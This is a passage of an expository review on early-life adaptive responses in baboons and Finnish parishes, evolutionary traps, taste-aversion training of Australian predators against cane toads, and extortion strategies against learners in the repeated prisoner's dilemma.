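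| Female | Early rain | Adult rain | Gap | Constraint only | Adaptive response only | Adult conditions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 20 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Among animals living in wet conditions, those that also developed in wet conditions should do better than those that developed in dry ones, whether a dry start does lasting harm (a constraint) or prepares the animal for a dry adulthood (an adaptive response). Studies of the Dutch famine of 1944–45 make the equivalent comparison, because the survivors grew up in a prosperous country, so these studies cannot distinguish a constraint from a wrong forecast. Comparing animals that live in dry conditions is more useful, because a constraint favours those that had a wet start, while an adaptive response favours those that had a dry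 one. But if both effects operate and are equally strong, the two groups will do equally well, and a researcher might conclude that neither effect exists.

Comparing A with D removes the gap and leaves the difference in early rain. But their adult rain also differs, and rain helps baboons at any age. The problem is general because the gap is computed from the early value. Fixing the early value and the gap, including its direction, also fixes the adult value, so the three can't vary independently.

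Malani and colleagues deal with this by leaving adult conditions out. They argue that the early environment and the later change come first in time and together produce the adult environment. Their regression is

y₁ = γ + γ₀e₀ + γ_d|Δe| + γ₀₀e₀² + γ_dd|Δe|² + γ₀_d e₀|Δe| + u

where |Δe| is the size of the gap, the γs are coefficients to estimate and u is everything unexplained. The squared terms allow an effect to level off. From the fitted coefficients, researchers calculate whether the outcome rises with e₀ and falls with |Δe|. In simulated data this method detected adaptive responses more often than the usual one, which looks for an interaction between early and adult conditions.

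This choice makes the effects of early and adult conditions hard to separate. If two animals have the same gap between early and adult conditions, in the same direction, the one with the better start also has better conditions now. An apparent constraint may therefore be only the benefit of a good adult life, and this ambiguity affects the study of real baboons below.

The gap test also cannot show whether the early change was a forecast. An animal may adapt to its present surroundings because it benefits immediately, then suffer if they change later. Water fleas grow a protective "helmet" when they detect signs of predators, which Malani and colleagues class as an immediate response because the fleas benefit at once. Locust wings are a clearer case of preparation, because their development depends on the conditions the larva meets but only the adult can use them. To tell the two apart, researchers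 have to determine when the trait becomes useful.

### Finnish parishes, 1751–1877

Hayward and Lummaa (2013), in *Testing the evolutionary basis of the predictive adaptive response hypothesis*, used church records from four rural Finnish parishes to check whether early hardship prepares people for later hardship. If so, people born in bad years should survive later bad years better than people born in good years. The records follow each person from birth to death in a period before modern medicine or birth control, when 42% of people died before the age of 15.

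Hayward and Lummaa measured each year's conditions mainly by the parish's infant mortality and the spring temperature, which affected the rye harvest. For early-life conditions, they averaged over the three years centred on the year of birth. They then analysed survival year by year in 4,251 children, 1,028 women and 1,008 men, and births to 629 married women.

When infant mortality was ten percentage points higher, the estimated odds that an adult woman died that year were about 35% higher. Cold springs around birth were also associated with higher mortality in children and adult women. But no analysis showed that people did best when early and later conditions matched. The only clear interaction was in the opposite direction, with children born around cold springs more likely than others to die in later cold springs. In one parish with harvest records, child mortality was highest when yields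 were low both around birth and in the current year.

The adult results are inconclusive. With infant mortality as the measure, the estimates leaned towards a benefit of matching for women and against one for men. With temperature as the measure, they leaned towards a benefit for men and against one for women. None of the four estimates differed clearly from zero. Chance would produce this pattern if matching had no effect, but the results don't rule out a modest benefit.

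Fertility provided little evidence either way, because neither measure of current conditions affected whether a woman gave birth. Hayward and Lummaa also could not test survival in the womb or in the first year of life. They think forecasting is most plausible at these ages, because a forecast would have to be right for only a few months.

### Baboons followed for five decades

Rosenbaum, Malani and colleagues (2025), in *Testing early life effects frameworks*, applied the new definitions to data from 1974 to 2023 on 295 wild female baboons at Amboseli in southern Kenya. Their two measures of early conditions were rainfall in a female's first year, which affects how much food there is, and her mother's rank at the female's birth. They used the mother's rank because high-ranking females get better access to food and daughters usually inherit a rank close to their mother's.

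Researchers studying baboons examined whether a female conceived in a given month (about 8,400 months), whether a pregnancy produced a live infant (about 1,250 pregnancies) and whether the infant survived to 70 weeks, roughly the age of weaning (about 930 births). Because a baboon has several chances to breed, they could compare the same female in years that resembled her infancy and years that did not, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between females.

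Neither early rainfall nor the gap between early and adult rainfall predicted conceptions, live births or infant survival. Rank had no clear effect on conceptions or live births, but two weak patterns appeared in infant survival.

Females born to high-ranking mothers lost fewer of their own infants, as expected if low rank in early life constrains later reproduction (p = 0.043). After adjustment for the number of tests, the estimated chance that this was a false discovery was 9.5%. Early rank was also strongly correlated with adult rank (0.71), so the pattern may simply reflect that females who rank high as adults raise more infants.

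Females also lost more infants when their rank was further from the one they were born to, as expected if the response were adaptive (p = 0.081). By the published figures, infant survival was about eight percentage points lower when the gap was one standard deviation wider. But the estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with no effect or one twice as large, and the adjusted chance of a false discovery was 44%. The losses could also have other causes, since baboons often rise in rank when their group splits up, which is disruptive, and may fall because they are ill or injured.

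Rosenbaum and colleagues conclude that neither hypothesis has compelling support in these data. The rainfall result is more precise than the rank result. On the published figures, a one-standard-deviation wider gap in rainfall is unlikely to lower infant survival by more than about three percentage points. But annual rainfall at Amboseli varies more than fourfold, and if one year's rain is a weak guide to the rain a decade later, an external forecast of rain would be unreliable. Theory would then predict no adaptive response to rainfall. Rank is more stable and so a better test, but the rank data are too imprecise to settle the question.

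The result also depends on the method. An earlier analysis of the same population concluded that females born in a drought bred less successfully when drought returned, and took this as evidence of a constraint. It classified years only as drought or normal, and used data from 50 females that had lived through both kinds of year as adults.

A hard start can still harm baboons. Earlier work at Amboseli found that females with several kinds of early adversity die much younger, and lifespan accounts for 80–90% of the differences in how many young they leave. The 2025 study measured how well females bred while they were alive, so it would have missed the effect of dying younger. The evidence from other wild mammals is mixed. Better early conditions are associated with greater lifetime reproductive success in bighorn sheep, Svalbard reindeer and spotted hyenas, but early drought does not seem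 to reduce fitness in elephants or banded mongooses.

### When the weak die young

In field studies, animals can also seem to have forecast adult conditions correctly when they made no forecast. Suppose that half of all females are strong and half weak, and that in a hard adult year a strong one raises three young and a weak one raises one. If all of them survive a gentle upbringing, they average two young in a later hard year. If a harsh upbringing kills four-fifths of the weak females and none of the strong ones before they mature, most of the survivors are strong, and they average about 2.7. Females from the harsh background then seem better prepared for hardship, although their upbringing didn't change how any of them developed.

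Rosenbaum and colleagues describe evidence that this happens in wild roe deer, and note that most human studies do not account for the possibility. It would tend to produce false support for forecasting, so it cannot explain why matching benefits were not found in the Finnish parishes. It could, however, hide some of the harm done by a bad start.

### Experiments on parents and offspring

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by assigning animals to conditions. Many have done this across generations, keeping parents in one of two environments and raising their offspring in either the same environment or the other, which gives all four combinations in the baboon table. If parents prepare their young for conditions like their own, offspring raised in their parents' environment should do better than those raised in the other.

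In a 2013 meta-analysis of experiments on plants and animals, Tobias Uller, Shinichi Nakagawa and Sinead English found only weak evidence that offspring do better when their conditions match those their parents experienced. *Environmental variation mediates the evolution of anticipatory parental effects* notes that the benefits of matching were small compared with the direct effect of the offspring's own conditions.

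However, an average over many species may be the wrong measure. Parents should prepare their young only where conditions tend to persist from one generation to the next. Frankenhuis and colleagues report that only seven of the 58 studies in the meta-analysis gave or cited any data on whether conditions persisted. The average may therefore be weak because it combines species that could forecast with species that had no basis for a forecast. But almost any negative finding could be explained this way, so the explanation needs its own test.

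*Environmental variation mediates the evolution of anticipatory parental effects* describes an experiment in which populations of a nematode worm evolved for 30 generations at a temperature that was new to them. In some populations, a mother's temperature predicted that of her offspring, and these worms came to reproduce best in the new temperature if their mothers had also lived in it. This maternal effect disappeared in populations where the mother's temperature was not predictive. Selection can evidently build or remove such a forecast, depending on whether the cue is useful. However, the paper describes the evidence from nature as mixed, even for environments that stay similar across generations.

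Individual experiments also show that a wrong forecast can harm offspring, and that the harm can depend on the direction of the error. In *Anticipatory parental effects in a subtropical lizard in response to experimental warming*, the offspring of parents kept in a warmed climate survived well in a warmed climate but not in the present one. The offspring of parents kept in the present climate showed no such drop in survival when moved to the warmer one. A test that treats both kinds of mismatch alike would understate the harm. *Preparing Offspring for a Dangerous World* reports a similar asymmetry in birds. Nestlings whose mothers had met signs of predators grew less well when their own surroundings were safe, while the nestlings of undisturbed mothers grew, if anything, slightly faster when their surroundings were dangerous.

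### What defenders can still claim

The best examples of successful forecasts come from short-lived animals with reliable cues. Day length indicates the season with almost no error, and a vole's forecast has to hold for only a few months. Root voles mature at different rates depending on their mother's day-length hormone and on chemicals from the grass she has eaten, as Berghänel, Heistermann and colleagues (2016) note in *Prenatal stress effects in a wild, long-lived primate*. *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* describes field crickets whose mothers had met a predatory spider. The young developed defences that improved their survival where such spiders lived, and they faced the spiders in the same place only a few days after the cue.

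Water fleas are harder to classify. *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* lists them among animals whose parents prepare their young for predators, while Malani and colleagues use the fleas' helmet as their example of an immediate response. Both may be right, since a flea might grow a helmet because of what it detects itself or because of what its mother detected, but only the second case is a forecast passed between generations.

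In long-lived animals, defenders of early-life forecasting can argue that the young forecast their own later bodily condition (an internal forecast) rather than their later surroundings (an external one). Berghänel and colleagues studied wild Assamese macaques, monkeys that live where food supplies are hard to predict. Infants whose mothers had been more stressed during pregnancy grew faster but acquired motor skills more slowly. The researchers favour an internal forecast because faster growth is hard to explain as a simple shortage of resources, and external forecasts should not be useful where food is so unpredictable. The study did not show that the faster-growing infants went on to have more offspring, which is what would make the response adaptive. Malani and colleagues add that an animal's internal state depends partly on its surroundings, so an apparent response to one may be a response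 to the other.

The evidence in people is weaker. Hayward and Lummaa cite a study of historical Québec in which the best season to be born differed between good and poor habitats, and people who later moved from one to the other lost the advantage. This is a benefit of matching early and later conditions, but the study covered only survival after the age of 60, when selection is weak. They also cite a study of Polish women that measured a hormone linked to fertility. If thinness at birth had prepared women for a hard life, those born thin should have coped better with heavy physical activity, but they did not.

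None of these studies rules out a forecast that helps people for only a year or two. The claim that famine before birth prepares a person for famine at 40 is much weaker, because it requires conditions to stay stable for decades and the best available test found no sign of it. Rosenbaum and colleagues cite a 2024 study of red squirrels in which a later boom in food made up for the harm that early adversity did to their lifespans. If early adversity had prepared the squirrels for scarcity, abundant food should have harmed them.

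Some cues may still mislead a whole generation of children, as the definition of a trap requires. Infants form taste preferences partly from flavours in their mother's milk, which normally indicate what foods they will encounter later. Formula lacks the flavours of vegetables, and *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* argues that formula-fed infants may therefore learn to avoid foods that would be good for them. Here the forecast has to hold for only a few months, and the change in the cue is easy to identify. Unlike a thin coat or a small pancreas, a dislike of vegetables can also be reversed later.

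## When learning frees an animal and when it does not

Nearly all animals can change their behaviour as a result of experience, so an animal that responds wrongly to a cue may be able to learn a better response during its lifetime. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* argues that the usual errors are nonetheless hard to correct by learning. The paper divides the process into four steps: the animal perceives a cue, responds to it, experiences the outcome and adjusts its behaviour. If any step fails, the animal repeats its mistake or dies from it.

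### How each step can fail

The animal may not notice the cue. Fathead minnows, small freshwater fish, can learn about an unfamiliar predator by sight. If human activity makes the water cloudy, they don't see the predator well enough to learn how to respond to it.

An animal cannot learn to avoid a trap if its first mistake kills it. The northern quoll, a cat-sized marsupial predator from northern Australia, often dies after biting a large cane toad. An animal that makes a choice only once, such as a fish that spawns once in its life, also has no chance to learn from the result. In both cases the outcome depends on the response the animal starts with, including how strong a sign of danger it needs before it flees.

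An animal can't learn from an outcome that comes after it has left. Many frogs lay their eggs in a pond and then leave. If a warmer climate dries the pond before the tadpoles can live on land, the mother never finds out, and she may choose the same kind of pond next time. An outcome can also come too soon. An animal on a railway line may have no time to act between noticing a train and being hit.

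Finally, past selection may have fixed the response so firmly that experience hardly changes it. Young salmon memorise the smell of their home stream during a short period of development and later use it to return there to breed. When pollution interferes with the smell, they are unlikely to switch to visual landmarks. Similarly, a very loud noise such as a gunshot can set off a startle response that grows stronger with repetition, so an animal may never learn to ignore the sound or treat it as a sign of food.

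Past experience can also slow the adjustment. Suppose a patch of flowers has had nectar on half of an insect's visits, and then dries up for good. Even before the change, five empty visits in a row would have happened by chance about 3% of the time, so the insect has reason to keep trying for a while. If the patch had never failed before, a single empty visit would be a clear sign of change. Psychologists call this slower adjustment after unreliable rewards the partial reinforcement effect. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* suggests that this effect may keep some plant-eating mammals sampling an unpalatable new plant, because their usual food plants also vary in how toxic they are.

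### Three responses to three kinds of option

The same paper sorts an animal's possible errors into a grid, according to whether an unfamiliar option is good, neutral or bad for the animal and whether the animal approaches, avoids or ignores it.

| Response | Good option | Neutral option | Bad option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Correct | Wasted effort: needs habituation | Harm: needs learning from the bad outcome, or reversal learning if the option used to be good |
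| Avoid | Missed benefit: needs sampling | Wasted effort: needs habituation | Correct |
| Ignore | Missed benefit: needs sampling | Correct | Harm: needs learning that the cue means danger |

*Sampling* means occasionally trying an option to learn its value. *Habituation* means gradually responding less to something that recurs without consequence, such as tourists walking past a nest. *Reversal learning* is needed when an option changes from good to bad or bad to good, as when farmers start spraying a crop that animals have always eaten safely. Honeybees and primates can do this, but an animal has to hold back a well-practised response long enough to try another.

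A harder task is set shifting, which means switching to a different cue when the old one stops being useful. For example, a bird that has always timed its breeding by day length might need to respond to temperature instead. Set shifting may be the only way out of many traps, but biologists know little about how often wild animals manage it.

### Mistakes that produce no evidence

An animal that approaches a bad option learns that it is bad, if it survives. In *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, a study of crimson-spotted rainbowfish, fish from waters without cane toads at first attacked the toads' toxic tadpoles as readily as native ones. They attacked less after repeated encounters, although individuals varied a great deal. Fish from waters with toads attacked less from the start.

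An animal that avoids a good option learns nothing about it. A prairie-chicken hen that stays off sprayed grassland never discovers that her nest would have done well there, and a ferret that has stopped investigating bird scent, as in the false-odour trial in New Zealand, doesn't find out when birds begin nesting. The animal can't tell a mistaken avoidance from a correct one, because nothing bad happens in either case. Fleeing from harmless things persists for the same reason. An animal that always runs from walkers never sees them pass by peacefully, so it has little chance to habituate.

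Fast learning can cause this kind of error as well as cure the opposite kind. Suppose a food is nourishing 90% of the time and makes the animal mildly ill the other 10%, and an animal never again eats a food that has made it ill. Within ten meals, 65% of the animals will have given up a food well worth eating, and none will discover the mistake.

Sampling corrects such errors, but it is worthwhile only under some conditions. Suppose that an animal has a familiar food worth 5 units a visit. Another food is worth 10 in good spells and nothing in bad ones, and only 30% of spells are good. The second food averages 3, so an animal that had to choose one food for life should stay with the first. But suppose the animal can try the second food once at the start of each spell and keep eating it only if the spell is good. If a spell lasts n visits, the average gain per spell is

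0.3 × 5n − 0.7 × 5 = 1.5n − 3.5

Sampling is therefore worthwhile if spells last at least three visits. If a bad sample also made the animal ill, and it lost 50 units instead of 5, spells would have to last at least 24 visits. Animals whose ancestors lived among many poisonous prey should be reluctant to sample, and may keep refusing new prey that is harmless.

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* predicts that animals will sample most readily if their ancestors' environment changed at a moderate rate. When conditions change too fast, what an animal learns is soon out of date, and when they hardly change, it seldom needs to sample. Animals can sometimes avoid the risk of sampling by watching what others eat or where they settle. Conservationists can use this by placing artificial signs of other animals in good habitat that a species has been avoiding.

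### Gannets that follow fishing boats

Learning can also lead an animal into a trap. Cape gannets, large fish-eating seabirds, have learned to follow fishing boats and eat the waste that crews throw overboard. This may be a good choice at first, because the birds get food without flying far. But the waste is poorer food than their natural prey and does not suit their chicks.

The four steps help explain why the gannets don't correct the mistake. They perceive the boat, fly to it and get a meal straight away, so normal learning reinforces the response. The harm comes later and affects the chick, and to learn from it a parent would have to connect the chick's poor growth with one of the many places where it had fed. This is a trap by the definition used here only if the gannets could still catch enough better fish. If their natural prey had become too scarce, following boats might be the best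 option left.

### Teaching quolls that toads are bad food

Since animals learn most easily from errors they survive, conservationists have tried to make a fatal error survivable. Their main case is the cane toad, which has spread across tropical Australia since people brought it to Queensland in 1935 to control beetles. Its poison is very different from anything in native frogs, so predators that eat frogs attack it and die. Scientific American's *Releasing Baby Cane Toads Teaches Predators to Avoid Toxic Adults* reports that yellow-spotted monitors, large lizards that Australians call goannas, have declined by more than 90% in most of the areas toads have invaded. Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* (2026) cites a prediction that the toads will invade the Pilbara region of Western Australia by 2041 if left unchecked.

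Quolls can learn to avoid toads through *conditioned taste aversion*. Many animals that feel sick after eating a new food avoid it afterwards, often after a single experience. Very small toads contain too little poison to kill a quoll, so feeding it one with a nausea-inducing drug added can train it safely. For the training to protect the quoll, it must then avoid large toads as well.

In *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator imperilled by a toxic invader*, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) tested this on 62 young quolls from a captive breeding programme near Darwin. They gave 31 quolls a dead toad weighing less than two grams, dosed with the drug thiabendazole, and left the other 31 untrained. When they later showed some of the quolls a small live toad, four untrained males attacked it, but only one trained male did, and he let go at once.

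The researchers then fitted the quolls with radio collars and released them at five sites where toads lived. They found nine untrained and four trained quolls dead. Toads had certainly killed at least seven of these, five untrained males and two trained males. Some of the untrained quolls died within hours, after attacking the first large toad they met. None of the confirmed toad victims was female, probably because females are more cautious with large, unfamiliar prey.

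These counts are too small to rule out chance by themselves. The main evidence is a statistical model of a quoll's chance of surviving each day. For females, the estimates were 0.94 with training and 0.84 without; for males, they were 0.88 and 0.58. Because these are daily chances, not the shares of quolls that survived the study, a true value of 0.58 would leave fewer than one in 200 untrained males alive after ten days. The estimates are lower than true survival because they count quolls that left the study area as losses. The comparison between groups still favours training, but most of the tracking lasted only days. O'Donnell and colleagues knew of at least four quolls that were alive four months later, and said that longer studies were needed to see whether the aversion lasted.

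Some conservationists soon became more optimistic. NESP Landscapes (2015), an Australian research programme, reported that trained quolls in Kakadu National Park had passed their aversion on to their young, and concluded that managers would need to put out baits only once. Passing on the aversion matters because quolls breed before they are a year old and many males die afterwards, so within a few years most of a population will never have eaten a bait. Indigo (2021), in *Effects of learning and adaptation on population viability*, also notes that a learned behaviour can spread within a generation and from one to the next.

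### When training whole populations failed

A larger trial gave the opposite result. *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level* (Indigo, 2023) describes seven wild quoll populations in the Kimberley region of Western Australia. Researchers put out training baits for three of them between 2015 and 2017 and left the other four as controls. They used camera traps to estimate quoll numbers before and after toads arrived. The control populations fell by 65%, and the trained ones by 94%.

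Training seems unlikely to increase a quoll's risk of dying from toad poison. The researchers did not assign the sites at random, so the trained populations may have been more vulnerable from the start. If so, training may have helped slightly, but far too little to save the quolls.

Indigo offers several other explanations. Most quolls in the team's trials had lost their aversion within 120 days, so those trained more than four months before the toads arrived could have been almost as vulnerable as untrained ones. Individuals also varied in how they responded, and the dose of the drug may have been too low. Earlier studies may also have mistaken an inborn aversion for a learned one. If some quolls avoid toads without training, they are the most likely to survive and have young that avoid toads too. The young in Kakadu could then have inherited their aversion instead of learning it from their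 mothers.

Lizards provide some support for this possibility. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist with a toxic invader* reports that about 40% of monitors from areas without toads refused to eat a toad's leg but readily ate a non-toxic food. If half of such lizards refused toads after training, that would therefore be evidence of only a small effect. The share that will eat toads falls to almost nothing soon after toads arrive. Learning, the deaths of less cautious lizards, or both could cause this drop.

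### Live toads as teachers

Trials with goannas suggest that the form of the lesson matters. Ward-Fear, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *Ecological immunization*, trained wild yellow-spotted monitors just before toads reached a floodplain in the Kimberley by offering them small live toads dangled from a fishing pole. According to Australian Geographic's *Baby cane toads to teach goannas important lesson*, no untrained lizard survived for more than 183 days, while trained ones survived for up to 500. These figures are the maximum for each group, so they do not show how much training increased average survival.

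*Eliciting conditioned taste aversion in lizards* (2017) compared training goannas on live young toads with training them on sausages made from toad meat. Both methods quickly made the lizards avoid live toads in tests, but only those trained on live young toads survived better than untrained lizards after release. Tests soon after training are evidently not enough to show whether an animal will survive among toads.

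In a field trial published in 2024, Georgia Ward-Fear and her colleagues applied the live-toad method to whole populations. Toads usually enter a new area as adults and breed there later, so the first toad a goanna meets is likely to be deadly. To reverse this order, the researchers chose seven sites in the Kimberley that toads were about to invade and released about 200,000 eggs, tadpoles and young toads at three of them over two wet seasons. Scientific American reports that goannas at the treated sites often survived the arrival of the adult toads, while goannas at the untreated sites almost disappeared. Wildlife agencies and Indigenous groups have begun to use the method.

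Like the failed quoll trial, this trial had three treated and four untreated populations, so differences between sites could have affected either result. Differences in method may also explain the contrast. A quoll that ate a bait learned about a small, motionless piece of food, while a goanna learned about a live toad. The goanna can also encounter young toads that stay in the area, which reinforces what it learned before it forgets.

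### Crocodiles and the need to repeat the lesson

A trial with freshwater crocodiles provides better evidence of how long the effects of training last. *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers and Bunuba Rangers put out 2,395 baits in the Kimberley. Each bait was an adult toad without its head, internal organs or main poison glands, injected with lithium chloride to cause nausea. The team hung the baits just above the water on five successive nights. Crocodiles took 92% of the baits on the first night and about half on each of the last three.

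To check whether the crocodiles were just full, the researchers also offered pieces of chicken on the first and last nights. At one isolated waterhole, crocodiles took 96% of the toads and 92% of the chicken on the first night, but 26% of the toads and 76% of the chicken on the last. They had clearly learned to avoid the toad baits in particular. But the baits were salty, and the team offered no toads without lithium chloride, so this comparison cannot show whether the crocodiles would also avoid a wild toad.

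The evidence for this comes from counts of dead crocodiles. The team baited Danggu Geikie Gorge in 2021, two years after toads arrived, and left Roundwater, a nearby group of pools, unbaited as a control.

| Year | Dead at Danggu (share of estimated population) | Dead at Roundwater (share of estimated population) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | No survey |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12, of which 3 after baiting (1.5%) | 8 (40%) |
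| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues report that mortality at Danggu fell by 95% immediately after baiting. That figure compares 30% mortality for the whole of 2020 with 1.5% for only the part of 2021 after baiting. Nine of the 12 deaths in 2021 came before the trial ended, so mortality may have begun to fall before the baits could have had much effect. The comparison with Roundwater makes it more likely that the baits helped, but Roundwater was the only control site and had at most about 30 crocodiles. The researchers also could not recognise individual crocodiles, so they could not check whether the ones that took baits were the ones that survived.

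Deaths at Danggu rose again in 2022, when the team did not repeat the baiting there. At another gorge, where the team did repeat it, crocodiles took many baits at first but lost interest faster than the year before. Some had probably forgotten the lesson and relearned it quickly. Others may have been newcomers, since baits kept disappearing for longer in stretches of river that crocodiles could enter from elsewhere. Ward-Fear and colleagues recommend that managers continue baiting for several years after toads arrive. Once toads breed in an area, crocodiles may learn to avoid them partly by eating small ones.

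Conservationists are still trying to train quolls. *Dambimangari rangers recognised for Indigenous-led science teaching quolls to avoid cane toads* (Clark, 2025) describes a trial on the Kimberley coast, where Indigenous rangers and the Australian Wildlife Conservancy are testing whether taste aversion can prepare quolls before toads arrive. If quolls there also lose their aversion within about four months, the rangers will have to train them shortly before the toads arrive and again afterwards.

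## Opponents who steer a learner

The conservationists who fed quolls nauseating toads, and those who spread bird scent for ferrets to investigate, controlled the animals' experiences to change what they learned. A player in a repeated game can do the same to an opponent that adapts predictably to its payoffs, by choosing moves for their effect on what the opponent learns as well as for their payoff in the current round.

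### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on this uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two players who meet once and care only about their own scores will both defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

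If the same players meet many times, each can respond to what the other did before, which can make cooperation worthwhile. *Tit for tat*, a well-known strategy that copies the other player's last move, did best in the tournaments Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and many writers took this as evidence that fair strategies succeed. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can instead enforce an unfair division of the payoffs.

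### Extortion with a factor of 3

The extorter's strategy consists of four probabilities, one for each possible result of the previous round.

| Result of the last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long game, these probabilities force the two average scores to satisfy

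extorter's score − 1 = 3 × (other player's score − 1)

whatever the other player does. Since 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, the extorter gets three times as much as the other player of anything they gain above that level.

Press and Dyson prove this by writing any weighted sum of the two scores as a determinant, a single number calculated from a square table of numbers. One column of the table depends only on the extorter's probabilities, and another only on the payoffs and the weights. If the extorter makes these two columns proportional, the determinant is zero and so is the weighted sum, which is why Press and Dyson call these strategies *zero-determinant*. A longer memory doesn't help the other player escape, because for any strategy that uses more of the past, some simpler strategy leads to the same scores.

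Suppose that the other player is a learner that starts by always defecting and keeps any small change that raises its own average score. The extorter's four probabilities give these results if the learner cooperates at random in a given share of rounds:

| Learner cooperates | Extorter cooperates | Learner's score | Extorter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 14% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
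| 50% | 29% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 46% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 64% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Each increase in cooperation raises the learner's score, so the learner ends up cooperating all the time. It then earns 1.91, more than the 1 it began with but well below the 3 that two cooperators would each get.

If both players have been defecting and the learner cooperates once, it loses 1 point in that round. The extorter then has a 7/26 chance of cooperating in the next round. If it does, it has a 1/2 chance of cooperating again after each round in which the learner defects. On average, the extorter cooperates in 7/13 of a round as a result of the learner's move. Each round of cooperation gives the learner 5 points instead of 1, so the learner loses 1 point at first and then gains an average of about 2.15. The extorter gains an average of about 3.46 points from the same move.

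The learner also can't gain by going back to defecting. Once it always cooperates, a single defection after a round of mutual cooperation would immediately earn it about 1.85 extra points on average. But the extorter would then cooperate less for a while, and the learner would lose about 2.37 points as a result.

Press and Dyson also simulated learners facing an extortion factor of 5. The learners changed their strategies in small steps that raised their own scores. In all ten versions of the simulation, which differed in how easily each part of the strategy could change, the learner ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 to the extorter's 3.94. Press and Dyson had no proof that a learner could never get stuck before reaching full cooperation, but they never saw it happen.

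An extorter can't increase its share without limit. As the factor rises, the extorter's best possible score approaches 4.33 while the learner's approaches 1, which leaves the learner almost no reason to cooperate.

### When refusing is worthwhile

A learner facing an extorter whose strategy never changes is not in a trap as defined here, because 1.91 is the most it can get. It is in a trap only if refusing to cooperate would eventually make the extorter accept a fairer division. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Refusing makes sense only if the proposer might respond with a better offer. A learner that keeps only the changes that immediately raise its score will never find out whether refusing would work, much as an animal that avoids a good food never learns its value.

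People sometimes make extortion less profitable than generosity by refusing to cooperate fully. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) paired volunteers with either an extorter or a generous co-player. The extorters outscored every person they played against but earned less than the generous co-players, because the volunteers held back from full cooperation. This reduced the volunteers' own earnings and reduced the extorters' even more. But in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) reported that extorters earned more than generous co-players.

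### Extorters in a population

Extorters do badly against each other. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the paper, the mathematical biologists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak point out that two players who each insist on the larger share get nothing. With a factor of 3 on both sides, the only scores that satisfy both equations are 1 and 1. If extortion spreads, extorters meet each other more often and lose their advantage. They also object to the phrase "evolutionary opponent", because Press and Dyson's learner is an individual that adapts, whereas evolution requires a population.

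Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, studied populations whose members copy successful strategies. They identified a group of *generous* strategies that always cooperate after mutual cooperation and punish defection only mildly. When the opponent defects, the generous player gets the lower score.

Suppose that a generous player always falls short of 3 by twice as much as its opponent does. Combining that rule with the extorter's gives these average scores for the player named on the left:

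| | Against a generous player | Against an extorter |
|---|---|---|
| Generous player | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Extorter | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The generous player loses to the extorter, 1.4 to 2.2. But it scores more than an extorter would in its place, whether the opponent is generous or an extorter, so generosity spreads in a large population. In a population of two, the extorter wins because it only has to outscore the generous player.

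Stewart and Plotkin's simulations are consistent with this. In populations of 100 that started with extortion, players evolved towards generosity. In other simulations, any strategy based on the previous round could arise. Unless they were very small, these populations spent over 100 times longer near the most stable generous strategies than expected by chance.

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* finds that extorters still play a temporary part in large populations, helping to move them from selfish strategies to cooperative ones. Extorters could also try to recognise one another and treat their own kind differently, but according to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012), any advantage would probably be brief because other strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition. The success of generosity also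 depends on fixed payoffs. In later work, described in the University of Pennsylvania's *Biologists Find Evolution Favors Strategic Cooperation and Selfishness*, Stewart and Plotkin let the payoffs vary and found that selfish strategies could do better.

### What no-regret learners concede

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much an opponent can gain against a widely used class of learning algorithms. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned over the whole game by playing the best single action in every round, with the opponent's moves unchanged. A learner is *no-regret* if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

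An extorter cannot lead a no-regret learner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. This learner compares its options with the opponent's moves held fixed. Defecting then always earns more, so the learner soon defects in nearly every round. Press and Dyson's learner cooperates because it judges a whole strategy by its average score, which includes the effects of the extorter's later reactions. It accounts for the consequences of its moves better than the no-regret learner does, and the extorter exploits this.

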